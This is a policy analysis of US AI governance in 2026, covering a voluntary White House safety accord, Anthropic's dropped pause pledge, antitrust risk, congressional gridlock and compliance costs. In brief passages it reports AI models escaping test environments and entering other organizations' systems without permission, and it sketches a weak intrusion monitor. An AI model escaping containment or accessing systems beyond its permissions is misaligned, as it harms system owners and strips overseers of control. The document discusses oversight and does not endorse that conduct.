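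On June 18, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to respond, and what criteria Commerce would use to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology. Five weeks later, two of the signers, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced separate bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would write emergency powers over AI models into law.

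## Voluntary commitments in place of law: the 2026 White House accord

Neither of those bills had passed when Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House on September 29, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that models had escaped their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026). After the lunch, Trump published the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to police their own models.

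### What the companies signed

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

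The companies committed to four layers of checks, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These controls have to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

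The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. On legislation, they wrote only, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, so this statement may matter more to the next Congress than to his administration.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of principles". A company that ignores the accord breaks no law, but the FTC might bring a deception case if, for example, the company advertised its outside audits and never hired an auditor. Most of the other promises are too general for anyone to prove that a company broke them.

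### Penalties, auditors and standards

The accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit pointed out. The missing standards matter most because an auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. For example, a developer could set its monitoring to raise an alarm once a model has tried to enter 100 outside computers. If the alarm reliably goes off at the hundredth attempt, the auditor could report that the control works, even though the model might already have broken into 99 machines.

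Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made this criticism more broadly, saying the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The annual audits in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act have a similar weakness, but officials could fine a company that skipped an audit.

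*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from rivals who undercut them.

The board committee is a weaker check at some companies, such as Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to make his managers fix problems. None of the four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government. The voluntary reviews of new models that Trump ordered in June are no more open. The White House briefed companies on the review framework but did not say whether it would be published, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

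### The task force and the first deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force, separate from the Justice Department's task force of nearly the same name. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), heads the new force. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

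The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, according to The Standard's *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force*. Its charter also covers how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and how agencies could respond better under their existing powers. Clayton emphasized competition, telling *The Wall Street Journal*, "The risk of not being first is high."

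Nothing the White House had released by October 5 gave the force a role in enforcing the accord, El Cronista reported. It has since begun to track what the companies do. Members of the force met all six signatories on December 3, and the White House announced the first dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
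|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

An auditor hired just before the December deadline could start work a month before the company must have minimum standards to audit against. Those standards are internal, so they may differ among the six companies. CNA's account of the meeting mentions the task force but not the ten-person committee that Trump described in September.

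### Two arrangements from 2023

Of the six companies that signed in 2026, all but xAI had made similar promises before. In July 2023 President Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks.

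Nobody formally ended the 2023 commitments. The companies had said they would keep them until regulations covered the same ground, which has not happened at the federal level. But no agency was responsible for checking compliance, so the absence of a formal end is weak evidence that companies kept them. The 2026 accord adds something, because an outside test of a model can miss problems that an audit of the company's controls would find. However, Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, have not made the new ones.

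Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 had more legal force. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. The order required the Commerce Department to make companies report any training of models with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter.

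Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. Three days later he told agencies to "suspend, revise, or rescind" what they had done under it, and to grant every available exemption until those changes were complete, according to CounselStack's copy of the text. A developer that had built a quarterly reporting system for Commerce no longer had a federal duty to use it.

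A future president or any of the six companies could drop the 2026 accord even more easily, because doing so requires neither revoking an order nor giving notice.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company's own safety policy can bind it more tightly than an accord, but the company can rewrite the policy. In September 2023 Anthropic promised that it would not train or release models above certain levels of danger until it had suitable safeguards. It said it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did.

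Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said governments had moved more slowly on AI safety than it had hoped when it wrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

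The first argument has some merit, since a pause by one laboratory would not stop the others from building the same abilities. But it also means the commitment failed in the situation it was written for. A company is most likely to need a pause when it is racing against others, which is also when pausing would set it back most.

OpenAI still has a pledge of this kind. Fortune reported in July that the company has promised to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level in its safety policy, until it can build better controls. Several outside safety experts believed the break-in at Hugging Face may have crossed that threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did, though it said it had deactivated the research prototype involved and restricted access to it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise, because the company decides when the threshold is met.

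### The antitrust suit

Anthropic's reasoning suggests that developers should pause together, but an agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements among competitors to limit what they produce, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

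On September 18, 2026, 11 days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Public calls by several executives for the same policy are weak evidence of one, and the First Amendment generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to regulate them.

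The accord may create a larger risk than those speeches did. Its signatories promised to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to CBS News, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in October that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. It did not help that Trump told reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other."

The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies do at the meetings. Suppose three developers share a method for testing whether a model can escape its test environment. Each can still release whatever it likes, and a court would probably weigh the method's benefits against any harm to competition. If the three also agree not to release a model for 60 days after it fails the test, customers wait 60 days for a product that one of the developers might otherwise have sold sooner. The companies could not easily defend the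 delay on safety grounds, because in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that competition endangered the public.

Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman is probably right about joint testing, but Amodei has more reason to worry about agreements to delay releases. The day before the accord, OpenAI reportedly cancelled a model release over safety concerns, which raises no antitrust problem because the company made the decision alone.

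In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could come quickly, since Ferguson helps to lead the task force and his commission enforces antitrust law. But the agencies would only be saying which conduct they did not plan to challenge, and subscribers could still sue. A formal exemption would normally need an act of Congress. Congress could also impose the same delay on every developer, so the companies would not need to agree with each other.

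### The case for voluntary rules

Voluntary rules can start sooner than laws. If the companies keep to the December dates, they will have external auditors a year before Illinois requires any, and Congress has not yet passed an audit requirement. Companies also know their own systems better than any agency does. Clayton has pointed to finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. The signatories can also change a standard at their next meeting, while an error in a statute may last for years. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NEPM that companies need this latitude to improve both the safety and the abilities of their models.

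The comparison with finance also supports the critics. Banks work with regulators who have legal power over them. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary program to supervise the five largest investment banks, relying partly on the banks' own risk models. By late September 2008 one of the five had gone bankrupt and two others had been sold or had agreed to be. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the program, concluding that "voluntary regulation does not work". The banks' failures had many causes, but Cox blamed their ability to opt out.

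The advantage in speed is also smaller than it looks because, as NEPM noted, the companies were already doing some of what they promised. Others can't learn from the results if companies keep them private, as the accord allows. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. He probably goes too far, since an auditor who finds a broken control in January could prevent an accident that a 2028 law would come too late to stop. His point about the race is stronger, since Anthropic itself gave the race as a reason for dropping its promise.

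Clayton's report is due around February 1, 2027, a day after the companies' January deadline, so he will have to recommend a role for the federal government before the new auditors have had much time to find anything.

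## Why bills stall: the causes compared across the cases

Congress, like the companies that signed the September accord, has put off the question of legislation. Observers usually blame the delay on one or more of seven causes: the Senate's 60-vote threshold, committees competing over AI, the dispute over state law, White House opposition, industry money, the election calendar, and a shortage of technical staff. If one of these is the main cause, it should be present at the point where each bill failed and weak or absent in the AI measures that Congress passed.

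### How political scientists explain gridlock

Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution and George Washington University, measures gridlock as the share of issues on Congress's agenda that Congress and the president did not act on. Counting laws is a poor measure, because a Congress with little to do may pass few. Brookings' *3 Charts that Capture the Rise in Congressional Gridlock* explains that she built the agenda from every policy issue raised in unsigned *New York Times* editorials, whichever side the paper took. Brookings' *Polarized We Govern*, a summary of her study of 1947 to 2012, reports that gridlock rose over half a century and reached 75 percent of salient issues, meaning those that drew at least four editorials.

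If three out of four prominent issues end without a law, the lack of an AI statute is an ordinary result. But the figure is more than a decade old and depends on which issues the editors of one newspaper thought important.

Political scientists also disagree about whose support a bill needs. Keith Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the important threshold is the number of votes needed to end a filibuster or override a veto, not a simple majority. If the 100 senators stood in a line from most to least willing to regulate AI, a bill would have to satisfy the sixtieth senator and, if the president opposed it, the sixty-seventh. Krehbiel therefore expects gridlock even when one party controls Congress and the White House, and he expects most successful bills to pass with large bipartisan majorities.

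George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, counts "veto players", the people or groups who must agree before a policy can change. Change becomes harder as their number grows and their positions move apart. Binder puts more weight on disagreement within each party and between the House and the Senate. Butler and a co-author suggest that members may block a proposal merely because the other party made it, to deny that party credit at the next election.

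### The causes set against five failures

The table adds private lawsuits to the seven usual causes, because none of the seven explains the 2024 privacy bill well.

| Cause | Privacy bill, 2022 | Privacy bill, 2024 | Ban on state AI laws in the budget bill, 2025 | Ban on state AI laws in the defense act, 2025 | FRONTIER Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-vote Senate | Never got that far | Never got that far | Did not apply | Contributed | Never got that far |
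| Committee jurisdiction | No | No | No | No | Contributed |
| Dispute over state law | Decisive | Contributed | Decisive | Decisive | Probably decisive |
| White House opposition | No | No | No | No, Trump wanted the ban | Possibly contributed |
| Industry money | Minor | Possibly contributed | Companies lost | Companies lost | Unclear |
| Election calendar | Minor | Minor | No | No | Contributed |
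| Thin technical staff | No | No | Minor | No | No |
| Private lawsuits | Contributed | Probably decisive | No | No | No |

Conflict over state law is the only cause that mattered in every case. Pelosi held back the 2022 bill to protect California's privacy rights, and Republican senators and governors turned against the 2025 ban because it would have stopped states from regulating AI. The FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors now disagree over whether states may exceed the federal standard.

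The filibuster is much less visible in these cases, as none of the five failures involved a lost vote to end debate. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light federal regulation, argues that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He is right about most bills, but the budget bill needed only a simple majority, and its ban still failed although Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. That fits Krehbiel's claim that gridlock occurs under one-party government, and it fits Binder's account even better, because House and Senate Republicans disagreed.

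Krehbiel's theory does not easily explain why the 2022 privacy bill failed. The bill left committee 53 to 2, so it might well have satisfied the members whose votes count in his theory. It failed because one person, the Speaker, controlled the schedule. Tsebelis's definition of a veto player covers this case more easily, since Congress needs the agreement of a Speaker who can keep a bill off the floor.

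Committee boundaries cannot explain the privacy failures or the 2025 ban, because each had a single lead committee in the House. They did slow the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which its sponsors split into 11 bills. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in June he would look to Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. The FRONTIER Act went to Guthrie's committee seven weeks later, and there is no public sign that he has scheduled a hearing. Neither Scalise nor Guthrie, the Republicans with the most control over the bill's progress, had adopted it as his own.

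No AI safety bill has reached Trump, but members may have held back because they expected a veto. The Associated Press wrote that he "has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry". The White House had mixed results on the 2025 defense act. It failed to add a ban on state AI laws, but it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese ones could. The president and his industry allies found it easier to keep a provision out of the bill than to add one.

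The privacy bills and the FRONTIER Act all came up in election years, with little time left before the campaign. After Democrats won both chambers this year, they had less reason to compromise on the FRONTIER Act. Outgoing Republican leaders, however, had a reason to hurry on chip exports because they could still set the terms in this year's defense act, as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* pointed out. The election calendar changed each party's bargaining position but did not prevent Congress from acting.

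Congress lacks technical staff, but this does not appear to be the main reason bills stall. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions. According to Lau and colleagues, a new House caucus on AI safety plans to help assess AI incidents by drawing on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, which suggests that members do not expect to find enough expertise in Congress itself. Even so, workable bills do not seem scarce. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm, and the FRONTIER Act impressed several specialists. Poor drafting hurt the 2025 ban but was not decisive.

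### Lobbying and election money in 2026

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is wrong about the two political funds that spent most directly on AI policy this year. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg story, gave these totals for the midterms:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
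|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Funders include | Anthropic and Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many ran in safe seats, so their victories are weak evidence of the group's influence. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's frontier law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. It spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him.

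That victory also hurt the fund in other ways. Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after employees objected. Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the fund in October. The fund also could not rely on the people it helped. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favor of state AI regulation.

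Steinhauser has a better case if he counts everything technology donors gave. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. But AI rules were only one of these donors' many reasons to give.

Lobbying totals are also hard to divide between supporters and opponents of regulation. POGO calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61 percent more than a year earlier, and about $37 million since the start of 2024. *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million for the quarter and attributes the gap to different accounting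 methods. Meta alone reported $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Not all of Anthropic's spending went toward opposing regulation, since the company has circulated its own safety bill.

The GAIN AI Act is the clearest case of lobbying that worked. At a December 3 hearing, its sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Nvidia reported spending about $6 million on all federal lobbying in 2025, so Banks's figure would mean that five-sixths of it went to fighting one bill. He was probably exaggerating, but the provision was dropped.

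Large technology companies also lobbied in 2025 for the ban on state AI laws, and they lost twice. NDTV Profit explains that blocking a bill is easier than passing one, because a bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and an opponent needs to stop it at only one stage. Lobbying may therefore help explain why weak safety bills stall, but it has not won the companies the federal law they want.

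Voters may limit the effect of this money further. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members to fear those voters more than the industry's spending. That is plausible for the next few months, but the next election is two years away and the industry will keep lobbying until then.

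### AI measures that got through

Ted Cruz, who led the Senate campaign for the ban on state AI laws, also wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19, five days after a House committee approved the ban on state laws.

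The two measures had the same champion, the same Congress and the same president. Civil liberties groups warned that the TAKE IT DOWN Act would lead platforms to delete lawful material, but neither party took up the objection. The act's victims were easy to identify, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. It also has no clause overriding state law, so the states kept their own bans on nonconsensual intimate images and no governor had a reason to fight it.

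A defense bill can carry a measure that few people oppose into law even after a veto, as happened earlier with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The act coordinated federal AI research and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It placed no duties on companies. Congress included it in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, which Trump vetoed on December 23, 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. The House overrode the veto 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13, so the AI provisions became law.

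That history is relevant to this year's attempt to limit sales of AI chips to China. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Trump did not sign the bill in 2020, but Congress enacted it anyway, so West's conclusion may still hold.

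As of December 5, the chip limits were in the negotiated defense bill for fiscal year 2027 but had not become law. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved their inclusion on December 3, and his was the last agreement the sponsors needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The package contains three bills:

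- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

Both chambers still have to pass the defense bill. Defense Daily called support for it "tenuous" in a headline on its early December page *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*, although Congress has passed a defense act every year for decades.

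A similar provision failed last year. In November, Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and on December 1 he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The scandal discredited the most effective opponent of chip limits, but the limits already had broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. After the scandal, Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip limits to the defense bill. The 2022 privacy bill passed committee by a similar margin, but the speaker opposed it.

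On December 3 Trump also signed a law to speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that it requires new data centers to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply. This appears to be the bill that Crowell & Moring described in November, after the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it. The law is only loosely about AI, but it shows that 60 Senate votes were available in the same weeks that the FRONTIER Act made no progress.

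Cost to companies does not alone explain why safety bills fail, since Congress has backed chip limits that are expensive: Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment, expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. Nor does the lack of a must-pass bill to carry them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed by itself, and the ban on state AI laws failed even though its supporters had two must-pass bills to choose from.

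The measures that advanced did not require Congress to decide how far to override state AI laws. Exports are a federal matter, research funding displaces no state laws, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act added a federal crime alongside the state ones. A frontier safety bill cannot avoid the question as easily, because California, New York and Illinois already regulate the same companies on the same subjects.

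Congress could pass a safety bill with no clause on state law, as it did in its law on intimate images. Developers would then have federal duties on top of state ones, and the bill would probably lose Republican votes, as would a bill that set a federal floor.

### The dispute over a new AI committee

Senate Democrats are debating how to move quickly on AI after they take over in January (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has proposed a select committee, a temporary panel for one subject, to coordinate work that several permanent committees now share. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has instead proposed a joint House and Senate panel to develop proposals that cut across the permanent committees' subjects, while those committees keep working on near-term bills. He also wants the full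 Senate to act faster on bills with broad bipartisan support in committee.

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint panel on the grounds that the threat from automated AI research is urgent. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a new panel, partly to protect their own jurisdiction, and say it could complicate work they have already begun. The Democratic leaders have not committed themselves. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel in the House. Chuck Schumer, who defeated Van Hollen in the December 1 vote for Senate Democratic leader, has not stated a position.

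Many committees have a claim to AI. Zoe Lofgren of California, who is likely to lead the House Science Committee, has named AI as one of her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee has the FRONTIER Act, while the foreign affairs and banking committees handle chip exports. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) report in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that the chairman had kept the committee out of interviews with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in one investigation.

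A new panel would help most if Congress lacked a common set of facts, since one staff could question the developers once instead of six times. It would help less with state law, where members already know the arguments and disagree. The House tried this approach on climate change in 2007, when Pelosi created a select committee. After the chairs of permanent committees objected, she gave it no power to write legislation. The Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the climate bill that the House passed two years later, and the bill died in the Senate for lack of 60 votes.

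The chip bills suggest an easier way around the problem. House and Senate leaders got the approval of each committee chair with a claim to the subject, ending with Scott, and then put the text in the defense bill. They could do the same with a safety bill if the chairs agreed on its content.

### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats when the new Congress meets on January 3. Republicans will hold 44 and at least 173, according to Lau and colleagues, which leaves three House seats unsettled. If every Democrat supports a bill and every member votes, the requirements are these:

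| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 of at least 173 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

The House will rarely be the obstacle, since Democrats can lose 41 of their own votes and still pass a bill. In the Senate, a bill will need four Republican votes if Trump accepts it and eleven if he does not. Josh Hawley, who has sponsored AI bills with two Democrats, could be one of the four. Finding eleven is much harder, because a quarter of Senate Republicans would have to defy a president of their own party.

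Those numbers also hold only if Democrats vote together. If six Democratic senators voted no, supporters would need ten Republicans to end debate and 17 to override a veto. Democrats already differ widely over AI. Trahan's bill relies on disclosure, audits and emergency orders. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence permanently and has proposed that the government take a 50 percent stake in the largest AI firms. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported, stresses preserving "American innovation and competitiveness."

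The newcomers will make some compromises harder. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law, has won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi held when she blocked the 2022 privacy bill. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI act, will also join the House. Both will probably be reluctant to vote for a bill that overrides their own state laws, but two votes will matter little when Democrats have 41 to spare.

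Reconciliation will not help because, although it would get a bill past the filibuster, the president would still have to sign the bill. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, said on December 5 that the White House had dropped reconciliation as an option for next year because it had been useful only while Republicans could pass bills by themselves.

The most important question for a safety bill is whether Trump would sign it. He has encouraged the industry to police itself, but he signed the permitting law and praised its Democratic sponsors by name. He also wants a national standard that displaces state AI laws, which only Congress can enact. If Democrats offered a standard that states could not exceed on some subjects, four Republican votes might be enough. If they insist on a federal minimum that states can exceed, they should plan for a veto and seek eleven Republican votes.

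Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework. He told the Associated Press that the framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. A law on those subjects might well pass, but it would do little about a frontier model that helps someone attack a power grid.

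### Disagreement or procedure

On this evidence, disagreement explains the stalled bills better than procedure does. The Associated Press reported on December 4 that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas belong in a final bill or on whether it should override state rules. When Ted Lieu rejected the June draft, he told reporters, "In Congress, you have to build a consensus." When members did agree, as on intimate images and on chips after the Nvidia scandal, the measures got through under the same procedures.

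There are two objections. The first is the 2022 privacy bill, which a single leader stopped after the committee had compromised on nearly everything. The second is that some of the disagreement may be tactical, as Butler's theory predicts. Lieu said in June that his commission would have a framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control", and a party that expects to win has a reason to save a popular issue for itself. But Lieu's commission was opposing a draft that a Democrat had helped to write, and Democrats gave Trump a signing ceremony for the permitting law a month after the election, so they do not seem to have been refusing every deal to deny him credit.

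Procedure matters because it determines how much agreement a bill needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Senate considers two versions of a frontier safety bill. The version with a federal floor gets all 56 Democrats and two Republicans, or 58 votes. The version with a ceiling gets 36 Democrats and 20 Republicans, or 56 votes. Both would have majority support, and almost all senators might agree on the audits, incident reports and emergency powers, but neither version would have the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

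Democrats could remove that obstacle by abolishing the filibuster, which takes a simple majority. The floor version would then pass the Senate and go to Trump. If he vetoed it, supporters would need nine Republicans in addition to the two they had to override him.

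## What unsettled rules cost developers and regulators

While Congress and the president disagree about state law, frontier developers have to plan around three state statutes, several executive orders, an export power that the Commerce Department can use again, and an accord that carries no penalties. Regulators also have trouble planning, because an agency cannot easily hire staff to enforce a duty that Congress may never create.

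### How predictable each kind of rule is

To plan ahead, a company needs to know what a rule requires, when it starts, who enforces it and how long it lasts. In the table, "good" means a company can find the answer in a published text, "fair" means it can narrow the answer down, and "poor" means it has to guess. The last row assumes Congress had enacted the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

| | What it requires | When it starts | Who enforces it | How long it lasts |
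|---|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier safety laws | Fair: clear topics, no minimum standard | Good: fixed dates | Good: state attorneys general | Poor: Congress or a court could end them |
| December 2025 order against state laws | Poor: "onerous" has no definition | Poor: agencies missed their deadlines | Fair: several agencies with limited powers | Poor: any president can revoke it |
| June 2026 export order | Good: no access for foreign nationals | Poor: about 90 minutes' notice | Good: Commerce | Poor: Commerce lifted it and can reimpose it |
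| White House accord | Poor: companies set their own standards | Fair: dates for the first steps only | Poor: nobody | Poor: any company can drop it |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Fair: Commerce would write the details | Good: dates counted from signing | Good: federal and state attorneys general | Good: no expiry date |

State laws are the easiest of today's rules to plan for, but companies can't be sure how long they will remain in force. Each new proposal in Congress for a federal ceiling, even if it fails, gives a developer in California another reason to doubt that the state's duties will last. Some of the uncertainty that companies attribute to state law therefore comes from the attempts to override it. Enacting a ceiling would end that doubt, as its supporters can argue, but the attempts of 2025 failed and left companies with the uncertainty and no uniform rule.

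The export order was clear about what it required, but no company could have planned for it with about 90 minutes' notice.

### Why companies put off spending

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, explained in a 1983 paper how uncertainty alone can hold back investment. His argument applies only when a company cannot recover the money it invests and expects to learn something useful by waiting. A company that waits gives up some early returns, but it avoids spending on a project that bad news would have ruined.

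Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compared an opportunity to invest with a financial option, which is a right to buy something later without an obligation to. Investing today uses up the option, so a project has to be worth more than it costs by enough to make up for the lost chance to decide later. That margin has to be larger when the future is more uncertain.

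The same reasoning applies to compliance costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large developer must decide in early 2027 whether to prepare for the outside audit that Illinois will require in 2028. Preparing now would cost $20 million for record-keeping systems, internal controls and staff. The company could instead wait until late 2027. If the requirement still stands then, rushed hiring and scarce auditors would raise the cost to $35 million. If Congress or a court has removed it, the company pays nothing.

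The expected cost of waiting is $35 million times the chance that the duty survives, which equals $20 million when that chance is about 57 percent. Waiting is therefore cheaper only if the chance of repeal exceeds about 43 percent.

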